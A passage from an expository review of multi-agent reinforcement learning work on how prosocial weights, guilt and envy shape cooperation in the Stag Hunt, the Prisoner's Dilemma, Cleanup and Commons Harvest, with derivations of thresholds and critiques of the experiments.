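The threshold given earlier for inequity aversion in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 comes from the same calculation. An agent with envy α and guilt β gets 3p − 4α(1 − p) on average by cooperating and (4 − 4β)p + (1 − p) by defecting, so cooperating is better when

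p > (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β)

Once β exceeds 0.25, more guilt (higher β) widens the cooperative basin and more envy (higher α) narrows it. A very envious agent, with α = 5 and β = 0.5, prefers to cooperate only if the probability that its partner cooperates is above about 0.95.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma. With R, P, S and T standing for the same four payoffs as in the Gathering and Wolfpack matrices, an agent cooperates when

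pβ(T − S) − (1 − p)α(T − S) > p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

On the left is the guilt that cooperation avoids, minus the envy it risks. On the right are greed, T − R, and fear, P − S, each weighted by the chance that it will matter. The same algebra holds for the Stag Hunt, which allows a direct comparison of the beliefs that different agents need before they cooperate:

| Preference | Stag Hunt, g = −2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
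|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | Never cooperates |
| w = 0.5 | 0.375 | Always cooperates |
| Guilt only, β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Envy only, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | Never cooperates |
| Both, α = β = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A prosocial weight makes defecting against a cooperator less attractive and reduces the loss from cooperating with a defector. Guilt has only the first effect, while envy increases the loss from cooperating with a defector. Neither player can punish the other in these games, so envy cannot help by deterring defection.

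Hashidate also shows that a prosocial weight can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose each agent gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −2. Fear (2) is greater than greed (1). An agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once w exceeds 0.25, but with a defector only once w exceeds 0.5. If every agent's weight lies between those values and the agents don't know one another's weights, universal cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, greed and fear are equal, so both critical weights are 0.25 and there is no such range. When fear is greater than greed, a moderate prosocial weight removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator, but each agent still needs to expect the other to cooperate.

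### From beliefs to policy gradients

For policy gradient agents, which hold no explicit beliefs, the partner's current policy takes the place of a belief about what the partner will do. In the matrix game, the expected update raises an agent's probability of hunting exactly when its partner's probability of hunting exceeds the threshold.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, used this to bound how often selfish agents find the joint hunt. If both start with random probabilities of hunting, the chance of success is at most

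1 − 1/(1 + ε)²

where ε = (h − c)/(m − g), the advantage of hunting with a hunter divided by the loss from hunting alone. This is the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold. It comes to 44 per cent in the example with g = −2. In one of the games that Tang and colleagues tested, joint hunting paid 4, foraging paid 3 beside a hunter and 1 beside another forager, and hunting alone cost 100. There the bound is about 2 per cent. They trained agents with PPO on four versions of this game, and the agents rarely learned to hunt together, least often where the penalty was largest.

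Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy gradient agents on their own matrix game, varying g and giving neither, one or both agents a weight of 0.5. Selfish pairs often failed to reach the joint hunt. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed success. This result is consistent with the belief model, in which more than half of the starting points are undecided when only one agent is prosocial. The model doesn't predict how those cases will turn out, but the experiment suggests that the selfish partner often followed the prosocial agent in hunting stag.

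Agents can also reach the better outcome without changing their preferences. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, mapped the basins of a Stag Hunt from a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0 per cent of these starting points, compared with 42.6 per cent when each agent's update also accounted for how its behaviour would affect its partner's later learning. If this correction stays on permanently, it can make learning settle at a point other than the true equilibrium, so Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend phasing it out once the agents are in the cooperative basin. A prosocial weight does not have this problem in a Stag Hunt, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium with or without it.

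### Groups of five

With more than two players, the influence of a single prosocial agent depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network. In each round, every agent chose one action and used it in a Stag Hunt with each of its neighbours. In a star network, one central agent is connected to four others, which have no other connections. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that all five would hunt. In a fully connected network, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

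The thresholds help explain the difference. With g = −2 and payoffs averaged over partners, a selfish central agent needs more than three of its four partners to hunt, while one with w = 0.5 needs only two. Once the central agent hunts reliably, each outer agent does better by hunting too. In the fully connected network, the prosocial agent is only one of each other agent's four partners. If it always hunts and the remaining agents hunt half the time, a selfish agent's partners hunt 62.5 per cent of the time on average, which is still below the 75 per cent it needs.

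Cooperation among language models also depends on how the agents are connected. *You Only Align Once* (2026) placed models trained to cooperate among unmodified ones. When agents broadcast their messages to the whole group, a single trained model roughly doubled cooperation. In a trading game where agents met in pairs, the trained models helped the others only once they made up a large enough share of the population. One uncooperative model cut cooperation from 62 to 13 points, so a central position amplifies an agent's influence whether or not it cooperates.

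In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), one learner with no social preference set off a cascade of cooperation among defectors on a ten-agent network. It did this through reputation, cooperating in ways that gave the defectors a reason to change and then rating them more highly when they did.

Universal prosociality was not enough in another game that Peysakhovich and Lerer tested. In the weak-link game, each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

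A × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort

All five agents do best if they all choose an effort level of 5, but any effort level they share is an equilibrium when A is greater than 1. Even with a high A and all five agents prosocial, the group coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium.

One possible reason is that high effort is rarely rewarded in an untrained group. If agents choose at random, raising one's own effort from 4 to 5 lifts the group's minimum only when all four others choose 5, which has a 1 in 1,296 chance of happening. The extra unit of effort lowers a selfish agent's reward by 1. For an agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, the reduction is 0.6, but A would still have to exceed about 780 for the effort to be worthwhile. Early learning therefore discourages high effort, and the preference weakens that pressure only slightly because it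 cannot make the other four agents choose 5 at the same time.

### When hunting takes many moves

Peysakhovich and Lerer next trained pairs of agents on four games in which the agents had to learn a policy to cooperate rather than make a single choice. Three took place on a 5 × 5 grid, and the fourth was a version of the Atari game Pong that the agents learned from raw pixels.

The grid version of the Stag Hunt, called the Markov Stag Hunt, contains two plants and a stag. A plant gives 1 point to whoever reaches it. The stag walks towards the nearest agent, though it can't catch one that keeps moving away. If both agents step onto the stag together, each gets 5 points, but an agent that does so alone is penalized.

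Another of the games, Harvest, has little in common with Commons Harvest. New plants appear at random regardless of how many the agents have picked, so the agents can't exhaust the supply. A young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Plants live for 20 steps on average. An agent that waits for a plant to mature risks its partner picking it young.

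In Escalation, the agents earn 1 point each whenever they step together onto the next lit square. If one breaks the streak, the other receives a penalty that grows with the streak's length, and the game ends. In Escalation Pong, both players similarly gain a point for every hit, and when one misses the ball, the other receives a penalty proportional to the length of the rally.

Higher penalties generally reduced coordination in these games, and prosocial preferences generally increased it. Payoffs changed smoothly in the two Escalation games because a pair of agents can learn to cooperate for a few steps, then for a few more. The Markov Stag Hunt and the plant game allowed less partial cooperation, since the policies that mattered were always or never hunting in the first and always or never waiting in the second.

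A single prosocial agent helped in the plant game but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what the agents encounter while exploring. An agent wandering at random in the plant game will often step on a mature plant and discover that it is worth more, without needing its partner to do anything at that moment. If one agent then learns to wait, more plants survive to maturity, and its partner can easily learn to wait as well.

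The payoffs make waiting especially easy for a prosocial agent. At w = 0.5, a young plant is worth 0.5 to the agent and a mature plant is worth 2, whether the agent or its partner picks it. Apart from the delay, the agent loses by waiting only if the plant dies before anyone picks it. It therefore has good reason to wait even with an impatient partner, which gives the partner time to learn.

The joint hunt has no such gradual start. The stag chases the nearer agent, so the other has to wander onto the stag's square at the same moment. If an agent steps onto the stag while its partner is on a random square of the grid, there is only a 1 in 25 chance that the partner is there too. A selfish agent therefore loses on average by stepping onto the stag if the penalty exceeds about 0.21. A weight of 0.5 raises this limit to only 0.42, so a prosocial agent still learns to avoid the stag under any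 substantial penalty. Two prosocial agents do somewhat better, because each has a reason to step onto the stag to save the other from being gored.

A variant of the game supports this explanation. When the stag ran away from the agents instead of towards them, they never learned to hunt, even at moderate penalties. The rewards for each event were the same, but the agents were less likely to capture the stag together by chance. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude, as Leibo and colleagues had, that how hard a policy is to discover affects which equilibrium agents reach. Counting joint captures early in training would test the explanation more directly.

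Tang and colleagues likewise report that giving both agents the sum of their rewards was not enough in complex multi-step games. They instead train separate pairs of agents on many random versions of the payoffs, keep the pair that does best under the original payoffs, and continue training it there. In the matrix game, ten random versions give a probability above 99 per cent of finding the joint hunt. The method works because the change in rewards can be temporary: once agents have learned to hunt together, the original rewards are enough to keep them doing so.

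### The risks for a lone prosocial agent

Peysakhovich and Lerer name three drawbacks of prosociality. If some part of the game is a social dilemma rather than a Stag Hunt, a selfish partner may exploit the prosocial agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent with w = 0.5 keeps cooperating with a defector, earning 0 while its partner earns 4. Learning may also slow down, because the partner's reward adds noise when the agent has little influence over that reward. Finally, a partner that cannot adapt will never join an agent that hunts alone, and a selfish agent would do better with such a partner.

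A smaller weight limits some of this damage. An agent with w at or below 0.5 accepts a loss only if its partner gains at least as much. At g = −2, such an agent stops hunting once its belief that its partner will hunt falls below 0.375, whereas an agent with w = 1 would hunt alone forever.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested a remedy for exploitation. Their agents played repeated games with strategies that could respond to the previous round. In one game, a player could give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs. When one learner tried to maximise the pair's total payoff, it tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, consistent with the 2017 warning.

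The remedy was a learner that also cared about fairness. It tried to raise the total payoff when the two players were earning similar amounts and to narrow the gap when they were not. Paired with a selfish learner, it usually reached mutual cooperation. Starting from mutual defection, where payoffs are equal, it began to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It then learned to cooperate conditionally, until cooperation became the selfish partner's best reply. The concern for fairness protected the learner only because its strategy could respond to its partner's last move. The benefit also took time to appear, and the learner earned less than a selfish one when the comparison stopped within about 20 learning steps.

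In repeated Stag Hunts, the same learner raised both players' average payoffs but could not guarantee joint hunting, even when both players used its rule. McAvoy and colleagues trace such failures to equilibria that are fair but inefficient and that no player can improve alone. Joint foraging is one such equilibrium. At g = −2, a player that starts hunting alone lowers the pair's total from 2 to −1, which serves neither of the learner's objectives.

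Another objection is that prosocial rewards require someone with the power to impose them. This applies mainly to schemes that alter every agent. A designer who controls one agent can set its reward without anyone else's consent, which is the case Peysakhovich and Lerer had in mind. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) kept their agents selfish but let each one give away part of its reward. In a one-shot game, giving always lowers the giver's own reward and can't change what its partner does in that round, so no gifts remain at equilibrium. Gifts still affected the agents' behavior during learning, and selfish agents that could give reached the joint hunt more often.

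## Cleanup: aversion to being ahead as an early signal

In the Markov Stag Hunt, agents had to capture the stag together before either could learn that the joint hunt was worth anything. Cooperation is similarly hard to learn in Cleanup, because an agent earns nothing while it cleans the river, and the apples grow later in another part of the map, where other agents may eat them first. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an early version of the paper quoted at the start, argued that guilt can supply some of the missing feedback by immediately penalizing free-riding, which here means eating apples without cleaning.

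### Keeping a running score

The formula for inequity aversion compares agents' payoffs, but in a game of 1,000 steps the final payoffs are known only at the end. Comparing the rewards at each step instead would be misleading. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one 20 steps later, the first would count as ahead by 1 now and behind by 1 later, although each has eaten one apple.

Hughes and colleagues therefore give every agent j a reward trace:

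eⱼᵗ = γλ eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here rⱼᵗ is the reward that agent j receives from the game at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is another number between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the old trace by γλ and adds the new reward in full. An apple adds 1 to the trace. If γλ is 0.965, about half of that remains after 20 steps and 3 per cent after 100.

Each agent then learns from a subjective reward:

uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

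(The equation as first printed has some misplaced indices. This is the form that *Fairness over Equality* gives.)

This is the earlier formula, except that the envy (α) and guilt (β) terms use traces instead of rewards. Dividing by N − 1 averages over the other agents, so in a group of five, the guilt penalty for being one apple ahead of a single agent is a quarter of the penalty for being one apple ahead of all four.

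An apple gives its reward once, but the penalty recurs at every step until the others catch up or the trace fades. Suppose β is 0.05 and one agent eats an apple while the other four have traces of zero. The agent gains 1 and loses 0.05 on that step, then loses about 0.048 on the next. If nobody eats anything else, the penalties add up to about 1.4, which exceeds the reward of 1 from the apple.

Fines also enter the traces. A fine takes 50 from its target, so at β = 0.05 an agent that was level with the target loses about 0.6 on that step and slightly less on each following step. Guilt should therefore discourage agents from fining one another.

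The agents also observe everyone's trace at each step. The critic now has to predict the subjective reward, and the traces help because they determine the size of the penalty.

### An early warning

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why agents struggle in intertemporal dilemmas. Agents must coordinate their policies as a group, and each must learn to associate defection now with a loss much later. Guilt could help with coordination by making defection less rewarding. It could help with learning by acting as an "early warning system", because the penalty for defecting arrives at the same time as the benefit.

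When a selfish agent stays in the orchard, waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and many steps later the agent finds less to eat. By then it and four other agents have each made many moves, any of which might have caused the shortage, so the learning algorithm needs a great deal of experience to isolate the effect of staying in the orchard. A guilty agent doesn't have to learn this connection for free-riding to become less attractive, because its penalty starts as soon as it eats more than the others.

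The penalty applies only when an agent is ahead of others, so if all five agents neglect the river and eat equally little, none of them is penalized. Guilt also gives no immediate reward for cleaning. It first reduces the value of staying in the orchard, so an agent gives up less by spending time at the river.

Cleaning can later reduce an agent's guilt penalty, because new apples let the other agents catch up. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents quickly learn by trial and error that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce this penalty. The feedback is delayed, since the apples have to grow and be eaten, but it can arrive sooner than a selfish cleaner's reward. Agents already in the orchard can eat the new apples while the cleaner is still at the river, whereas a selfish cleaner gains nothing until it has walked back and eaten one itself.

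Agents can avoid guilt even more quickly by stopping eating, but this does nothing for the group. Whether they end up doing this depends on the strength of their aversion to being ahead.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt could also keep a cooperating agent from learning to defect. The agent has to explore before it can defect skilfully, and guilt may cancel the small gains from its first clumsy attempts. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for Gathering, a prosocial weight could keep an agent with poor aim peaceful. The effect should be weaker in Cleanup, because free-riding requires little skill beyond eating apples, which every agent has to learn anyway.

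### Two cleaners out of five

To test the idea, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a policy gradient method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had 24 parallel learners. Some groups were selfish, some had guilt, and some had envy.

The selfish groups did not reach a good collective outcome. In groups where all five agents had guilt, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. The agents solved the dilemma by dividing the labour, even though all five had the same preference.

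Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup. It can motivate an agent to fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

The researchers also measured the amount of waste cleaned and the equality of the agents' returns. Their equality score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 when everyone earns the same. If two agents cleaned all the time and ate nothing while the other three ate equal amounts, the score would be 0.6. The equality score is needed alongside the collective return because a group can produce many apples through a division of labour that leaves some members with very few.

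The type of dilemma may partly explain why guilt worked. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that Hughes and colleagues' Schelling diagram for Cleanup showed greed, and that people playing the game faced the same pattern of incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt reduced the gain from exploiting a cooperator but did not change the incentives of a player facing a defector. That limitation matters less in Cleanup because there are no apples to eat when nobody else cleans, so an agent gives up little by going to the river.

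To train the cooperators in the diagram, the researchers gave a small reward for the group's success to the agents that could clean. The diagram therefore shows what cleaning earns for agents that had help learning it, and selfish agents may never become that skilled.

Mohamed and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with PPO in place of A3C. Their agents saw the whole map and trained for 5 million steps. Over eight runs, groups of five agents with guilt averaged 964 apples per episode, while selfish groups averaged 248. The benefit of guilt therefore does not depend on the original algorithm. The poorest agent collected about 96 apples, compared with 5 in selfish groups, though an equal share would have been 193.

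The benefit depended on group size. With three agents, guilt raised the average from 373 apples to 820. With seven, the averages were 313 without guilt and 345 with it, and both varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

### How strong is a guilt of 0.05?

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a β of 0.05, well below the 0.25 needed to make cooperation stable in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If 0.05 were also too small to change the incentives in Cleanup, the agents' cooperation would have to come from an effect on learning.

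The guilt weight must be even higher in a simple model that treats the lines on the Schelling diagram as straight and parallel. In this model, an agent with guilt weight k does better by cooperating than by defecting once the share of cooperators exceeds 1/k. A share can't exceed 1, so guilt can make cooperation the better choice only if k is greater than 1.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a free-rider always earns G more than a cooperator, and let x be the share of the other agents who cooperate. By free-riding, an agent gains G. It is then ahead of the cooperators by G and level with the other free-riders, so its guilt costs it k × x × G. Cooperating is better when

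k × x × G > G

which means x > 1/k. At k = 2, more than half of the others must cooperate. At k = 1.25, more than 80 per cent must.

This version ignores the benefit that an agent gets from its own contribution. Suppose cooperating costs an agent c but returns b of that to it through the public good, with b smaller than c. An agent then gains only c − b by free-riding, while the gap between it and each cooperator is still c. The condition becomes

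x > (1 − b/c) / k

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 fits this description with b = 3 and c = 4. The right-hand side is then 0.25/k, which equals the threshold found earlier for an agent with guilt and no envy. The stricter rule, 1/k, applies to large groups, where one agent's work makes almost no difference to its own reward.

Either way, 0.05 looks far too small, but both conditions leave out the running sums. If one agent earns a steady g more per step than another, the gap between their traces grows until it reaches

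g + γλg + (γλ)²g + … = g / (1 − γλ)

The trace multiplies a steady gap by 1/(1 − γλ), and the effective guilt weight is β times that amount.

Hughes and colleagues do not report their values of γ and λ. The closest guide is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a discount factor of 0.99 and a trace that kept 0.975 of its value at each step. If we take γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975 as an illustration, γλ is about 0.965 and the multiplier is about 29. A β of 0.05 then has an effective weight of about 1.4, above the theoretical minimum of 1.

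| Share of the trace kept per step | Multiplier | Effective weight at β = 0.05 | The same, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.965 (0.99 × 0.975) | 29 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| 0.975 | 40 | 2.00 | 1.44 |

The last column accounts for the time the trace takes to build up. An agent that starts free-riding gets its extra apples at once but reaches the full penalty only later, and with γ = 0.99 it gives later penalties less weight. Over the whole future, the effective weight is β/(1 − γ × γλ), which is 1.13 in the illustration, still slightly above 1. If the trace had kept only 95 per cent of its value per step, the same β would have given a weight below 1.

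A β of 0.05 can be a strong preference when the trace fades slowly, so a small β doesn't show that guilt was too weak to change the agents' incentives.

Hughes and colleagues found similar evidence in another experiment, a small game modelled on the Dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. One agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that moves the ones it has not yet eaten to the other agent's room. Doing so can only reduce its own reward, and selfish agents did not learn to press the button. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. In a one-shot version, giving away an apple lowers the agent's reward by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.5. If these agents also had a β near 0.05, the multiplying effect of the trace would explain why they gave anything away. The game requires little long-term credit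 assignment, so a change in the agents' preferences best explains the result.

Guilt can become too strong by the same arithmetic. In a group of five with an effective weight of 1.44, if two agents clean and eat nothing, each of the other three loses 72 per cent of the value of its apples to guilt. If three agents clean, the other two lose 108 per cent, so they would do better not to eat. Doubling β would make eating a net loss even with two cleaners.

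When Mohamed and colleagues gave their agents a strong aversion to being ahead, the agents stopped eating, and the groups harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. For groups of three and seven, they selected a β of only 0.03. They suggest that the trace is partly responsible because it counts only past rewards. A cleaner looks far behind even when apples are about to grow for it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also argue that comparing past rewards causes problems in games with a lot of randomness.

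The straight-line theory only loosely fits the observed division of labour. When two of five agents clean, each cleaner has one cooperator among the other four agents, so x is 0.25. At a weight of 1.44, the simple rule requires x to exceed 0.69, so both cleaners would do better to return to the orchard unless their own work benefits them substantially. Under the fuller condition, each cleaner would have to recover at least 64 per cent of the cost of cleaning, which is possible if apples would become scarce as soon as either cleaner stopped. The other three agents would have no reason to join in if a third cleaner recovered less than 28 per cent of its cost.

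Returns that fall in this way would produce a curve rather than a straight line. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues made a related point, that it was unclear why the diagram should be linear in the number of cooperators. The theory gives a useful sense of how strong guilt must be, but it can't predict how many agents will clean.

### Delaying the penalty

If guilt can change incentives by itself, the claim about learnability needs separate evidence. Hughes and colleagues provided that evidence with the delay test mentioned earlier, in which guilt no longer helped in Cleanup when the penalty arrived late.

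This result shows that the timing of the penalty matters. The delayed penalty also adds negative rewards to the game and extra variation to training, so these alone do not explain the original benefit. The result is what we would expect if guilt works by linking free-riding to an immediate penalty, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that better credit assignment over time is an important part of guilt's effect.

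However, the test doesn't hold incentives constant. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a penalty only 61 per cent of its weight if it comes 50 steps late, and 37 per cent if it comes 100 steps late. This matters a great deal when the preference is only just strong enough to deter free-riding. In the illustration above, the effective weight with discounting was 1.13, and a delay of 12 steps would bring it below 1. If the trace kept 0.975 of its value per step, the weight would be 1.44 and a delay of 37 steps would bring it below 1. Once the weight is below 1, free-riding gives a higher return even for an agent that understands the game perfectly. Hughes and colleagues do not state how long their delay was, so a loss of incentive could account for some or all of the result.

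A late penalty can also discourage the wrong action. If an agent eats several apples, walks to the river and starts to clean just as the penalty for eating arrives, the algorithm may make cleaning less likely. The critic's task is also harder, because the traces the agent currently sees don't match the penalty it is about to receive. The delayed agents may therefore have done badly because the signal was misleading, which is a stronger handicap than having no early warning. This is still an effect on learning, but it makes the comparison less informative about how much the immediate signal helps.

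A cleaner test would offset discounting by multiplying the delayed penalty by 1/γᴰ for a delay of D steps, which is about 1.65 for 50 steps at γ = 0.99. Any penalties still due at the end of the episode would have to be applied on the last step, with a smaller correction. Every policy would then have the same discounted return as it does with immediate guilt. If cooperation still collapsed, the cause would have to be the learning process.

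Another option is to remove the guilt after the agents have learned to clean, then continue training them on their own rewards. If they kept cleaning, they would have needed guilt only to find a policy that selfish agents could sustain. If they gradually returned to the orchard, they would also have needed it to keep cleaning worthwhile. Tang and colleagues used temporary changes of reward in this way in the Stag Hunt, where the joint hunt is stable for selfish agents. Cleanup is a harder case because an agent is tempted to free-ride even when the others cooperate.

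On the existing evidence, the timing of guilt affects whether agents learn to cooperate, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much from incentives.

### Why most of the group needs the preference

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilt works in Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group has it. In the formula, guilt depends on how many agents are behind, so it gives an agent no reason to clean for companions that are already ahead of it. A single guilty agent among four selfish ones that stay in the orchard feels little guilt, so it has little reason to behave differently.

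If selfish agents never clean, the 1/k rule gives a rough estimate of how many agents must have the preference. In a group of five with an effective weight of 1.44, a guilty agent cooperates only if at least three of the other four do, so at least four of the five must have the preference. At a weight of 1.13, all five must have it. Cleanup may require fewer, since a cleaner benefits from some of its own work, but each selfish agent still leaves the group with one fewer potential cooperator.

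A selfish agent that joins a guilty group does well because it eats the apples that the others' cleaning produces and receives no penalty for being ahead. The guilty agents have no way to respond to it specifically. Their guilt doesn't increase when another agent overtakes them, and it discourages fining. Agents with only this preference therefore lack the protection that McAvoy and colleagues found in repeated games, where a learner concerned with fairness could make its cooperation depend on what its partner had just done.

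This exploitation has limits. Unlike the prosocial agent described earlier, a guilty agent defects against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it is not ahead and so has no penalty to avoid. In Cleanup, a guilty agent that falls behind everyone else can likewise eat without guilt until it catches up. The greater risk to the group may be that its members stop cleaning one after another, because each one that stops leaves fewer cooperators for the rest to feel guilty about.

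The usefulness of this work depends on who controls the agents, as a conference reviewer pointed out to Hughes and colleagues. The reviewer asked why a designer who controls every agent wouldn't train them all to maximise their joint reward. If the designer controls only some, guilt seems a bad choice because it makes an agent "very exploitable". The reviewer thought the work could also help study how such preferences might evolve, and asked for the rewards that each type of agent earns in mixed groups. Natural selection would favour the agents that earn more in those groups, even if a group made up entirely of guilty agents would do better than a selfish one.

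## Commons Harvest: aversion to being behind, and costly punishment

In Commons Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples on the trees so that more can grow. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt, which had been very effective in Cleanup, helped only slightly here. Envy had not increased cooperation in Cleanup, but it brought a large improvement in Commons Harvest because it gave agents a reason to use the fining beam.

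### One envious agent among five

Groups of five selfish agents did badly in this game too. Hughes and colleagues compared groups by collective return (the number of apples eaten) and sustainability (the average step at which agents collect rewards). In a 1,000-step episode, a group that harvests steadily has a sustainability of about 500, while one that strips the map in the first 200 steps has about 100.

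When all five agents had guilt, the three measures rose a little. Envy raised them much more, even when only one agent was envious and the other four were selfish. In Cleanup, by contrast, guilt had worked only when most of the group had it.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the weak effect of guilt to its noisy signal. An agent's guilt depends on how much more it has eaten than the others, which varies with the quickly changing layout of apples around each agent. An agent in a dense patch might eat ten apples with little harm to regrowth, yet be penalized for pulling ahead. Another might eat the last apple in a sparse patch, which stops the patch from regrowing for the rest of the episode, but incur no penalty because it is still behind. Guilt therefore doesn't reliably follow harmful acts. Restraint on an open map is also hard to produce with other preferences. Guo and colleagues found that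 agents there harvested sustainably only when they shared a common reward.

### Why an envious agent fires

A selfish agent gains nothing directly from the fining beam. A hit reduces the target's reward by 50 and the user's by 1, and the target stays on the map and can go on eating. The user can benefit only if the target learns to eat less, and everyone then shares the extra apples, including agents that never fired. Punishing is therefore a sacrifice for the group, much like cleaning the river. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) calls it "second-order altruism" and reports that giving standard independent learners a punishing action was often not enough to produce cooperation. In the earlier twelve-player commons game, the time-out beam did benefit the shooter directly, because removing a rival for 25 steps left the shooter more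 apples.

Envy gives an agent an immediate reason to fire. Suppose α is 5, as in the best runs of Hughes and colleagues, and a rival's reward trace is g above the agent's own. In a group of five, that rival adds 5/4 × g, or 1.25g, to the agent's penalty at every step. A hit lowers the rival's trace by 50, which removes this part of the penalty, but it also lowers the agent's own trace by 1. If the other three agents are level or ahead, the agent falls further behind each of them, adding 3.75 to its penalty. Firing therefore reduces the total penalty when g exceeds 3.

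The relief lasts as long as the traces do. With the settings used to illustrate guilt in Cleanup (γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975), an agent that hits a rival who is 4 ahead loses 1 in reward, but reduces its penalty for being behind by 1.25 on the first step and by about 28 in total after discounting. A shot that misses carries no penalty, so the agent can practise aiming with little loss of reward.

A selfish agent eating nearby gains a reward of 1 per apple and loses 50 per fine, so eating lowers its expected reward once the chance of a fine exceeds 2 per cent per apple. The fine arrives while the agent is still in the patch, whereas the damage from over-harvesting appears many steps later. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe punishment as a shaping reward that discourages over-harvesting at the right time and place. Unlike the potential-based shaping that Lu and colleagues studied, fines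 do not cancel out over an episode, so they can change which policies are worthwhile.

### What the fines cost

Envy raised the number of apples eaten far more than it raised the collective return, which, unlike the apple count, includes fines. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient and compare it to laboratory games in which people also spend heavily on punishing one another.

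Each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) list a collective reward in Harvest of 750 for inequity-averse agents and 485 for selfish agents from their own training runs. Fifteen hits would lower the total by 765, more than the inequity-averse group's entire reward.

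*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) also found that more cooperation did not mean more reward. It compared punishment by the victim of a defection with punishment by a third party. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation by the end of training, but punishment by victims produced the highest total reward.

Harvest scores can also be misleadingly high. Jaques and colleagues found that one agent sometimes never learned to collect apples, and the group's reward then became very high because four harvesters deplete the apples less than five do. They discarded such runs and report that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. Similarly, in the version of the game that Willis and colleagues used, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven exhausted them.

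One agent's failure to learn could therefore look like restraint by the whole group. Fines could produce the same result by driving one agent away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues report three measures for Harvest, but not equality, which would help reveal such a case.

### A theory of envy with fines

Hughes and colleagues' theory of envy uses the same straight, parallel reward lines as their theory of guilt. Over a short period, an agent that over-harvests earns G more than one that holds back. If x is the share of agents that cooperate, the group's average reward exceeds a cooperator's by (1 − x)G.

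Envy costs each cooperator an amount proportional to this shortfall, k_C(1 − x)G. It also leads agents to fire. The theory assumes that the fines cost each defector a larger amount, k_D(1 − x)G. Cooperating is then better when

(k_D − k_C)(1 − x)G > G

which gives

x < 1 − 1/(k_D − k_C)

Hughes and colleagues require only that k_D be larger than k_C, but the inequality shows that k_D must exceed k_C by more than 1. Otherwise, defecting is better even when nobody cooperates. Cooperating is better while fewer than half of the agents cooperate if the difference is 2, and while fewer than 80 per cent do if it is 5.

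The inequality for guilt was reversed (x > 1/k), so guilt supports cooperation only after enough agents already cooperate. Envy with fines makes cooperation attractive when few agents cooperate, but this effect weakens as cooperation spreads, because fewer agents are ahead and there are fewer fines. The theory therefore predicts a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

The real game may be more favourable than this. If fear is the only motive to over-harvest, as in Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagram, fines would be needed only while few agents hold back. In Willis and colleagues' diagram, defecting always earned more, so fines would still be needed once many agents hold back.

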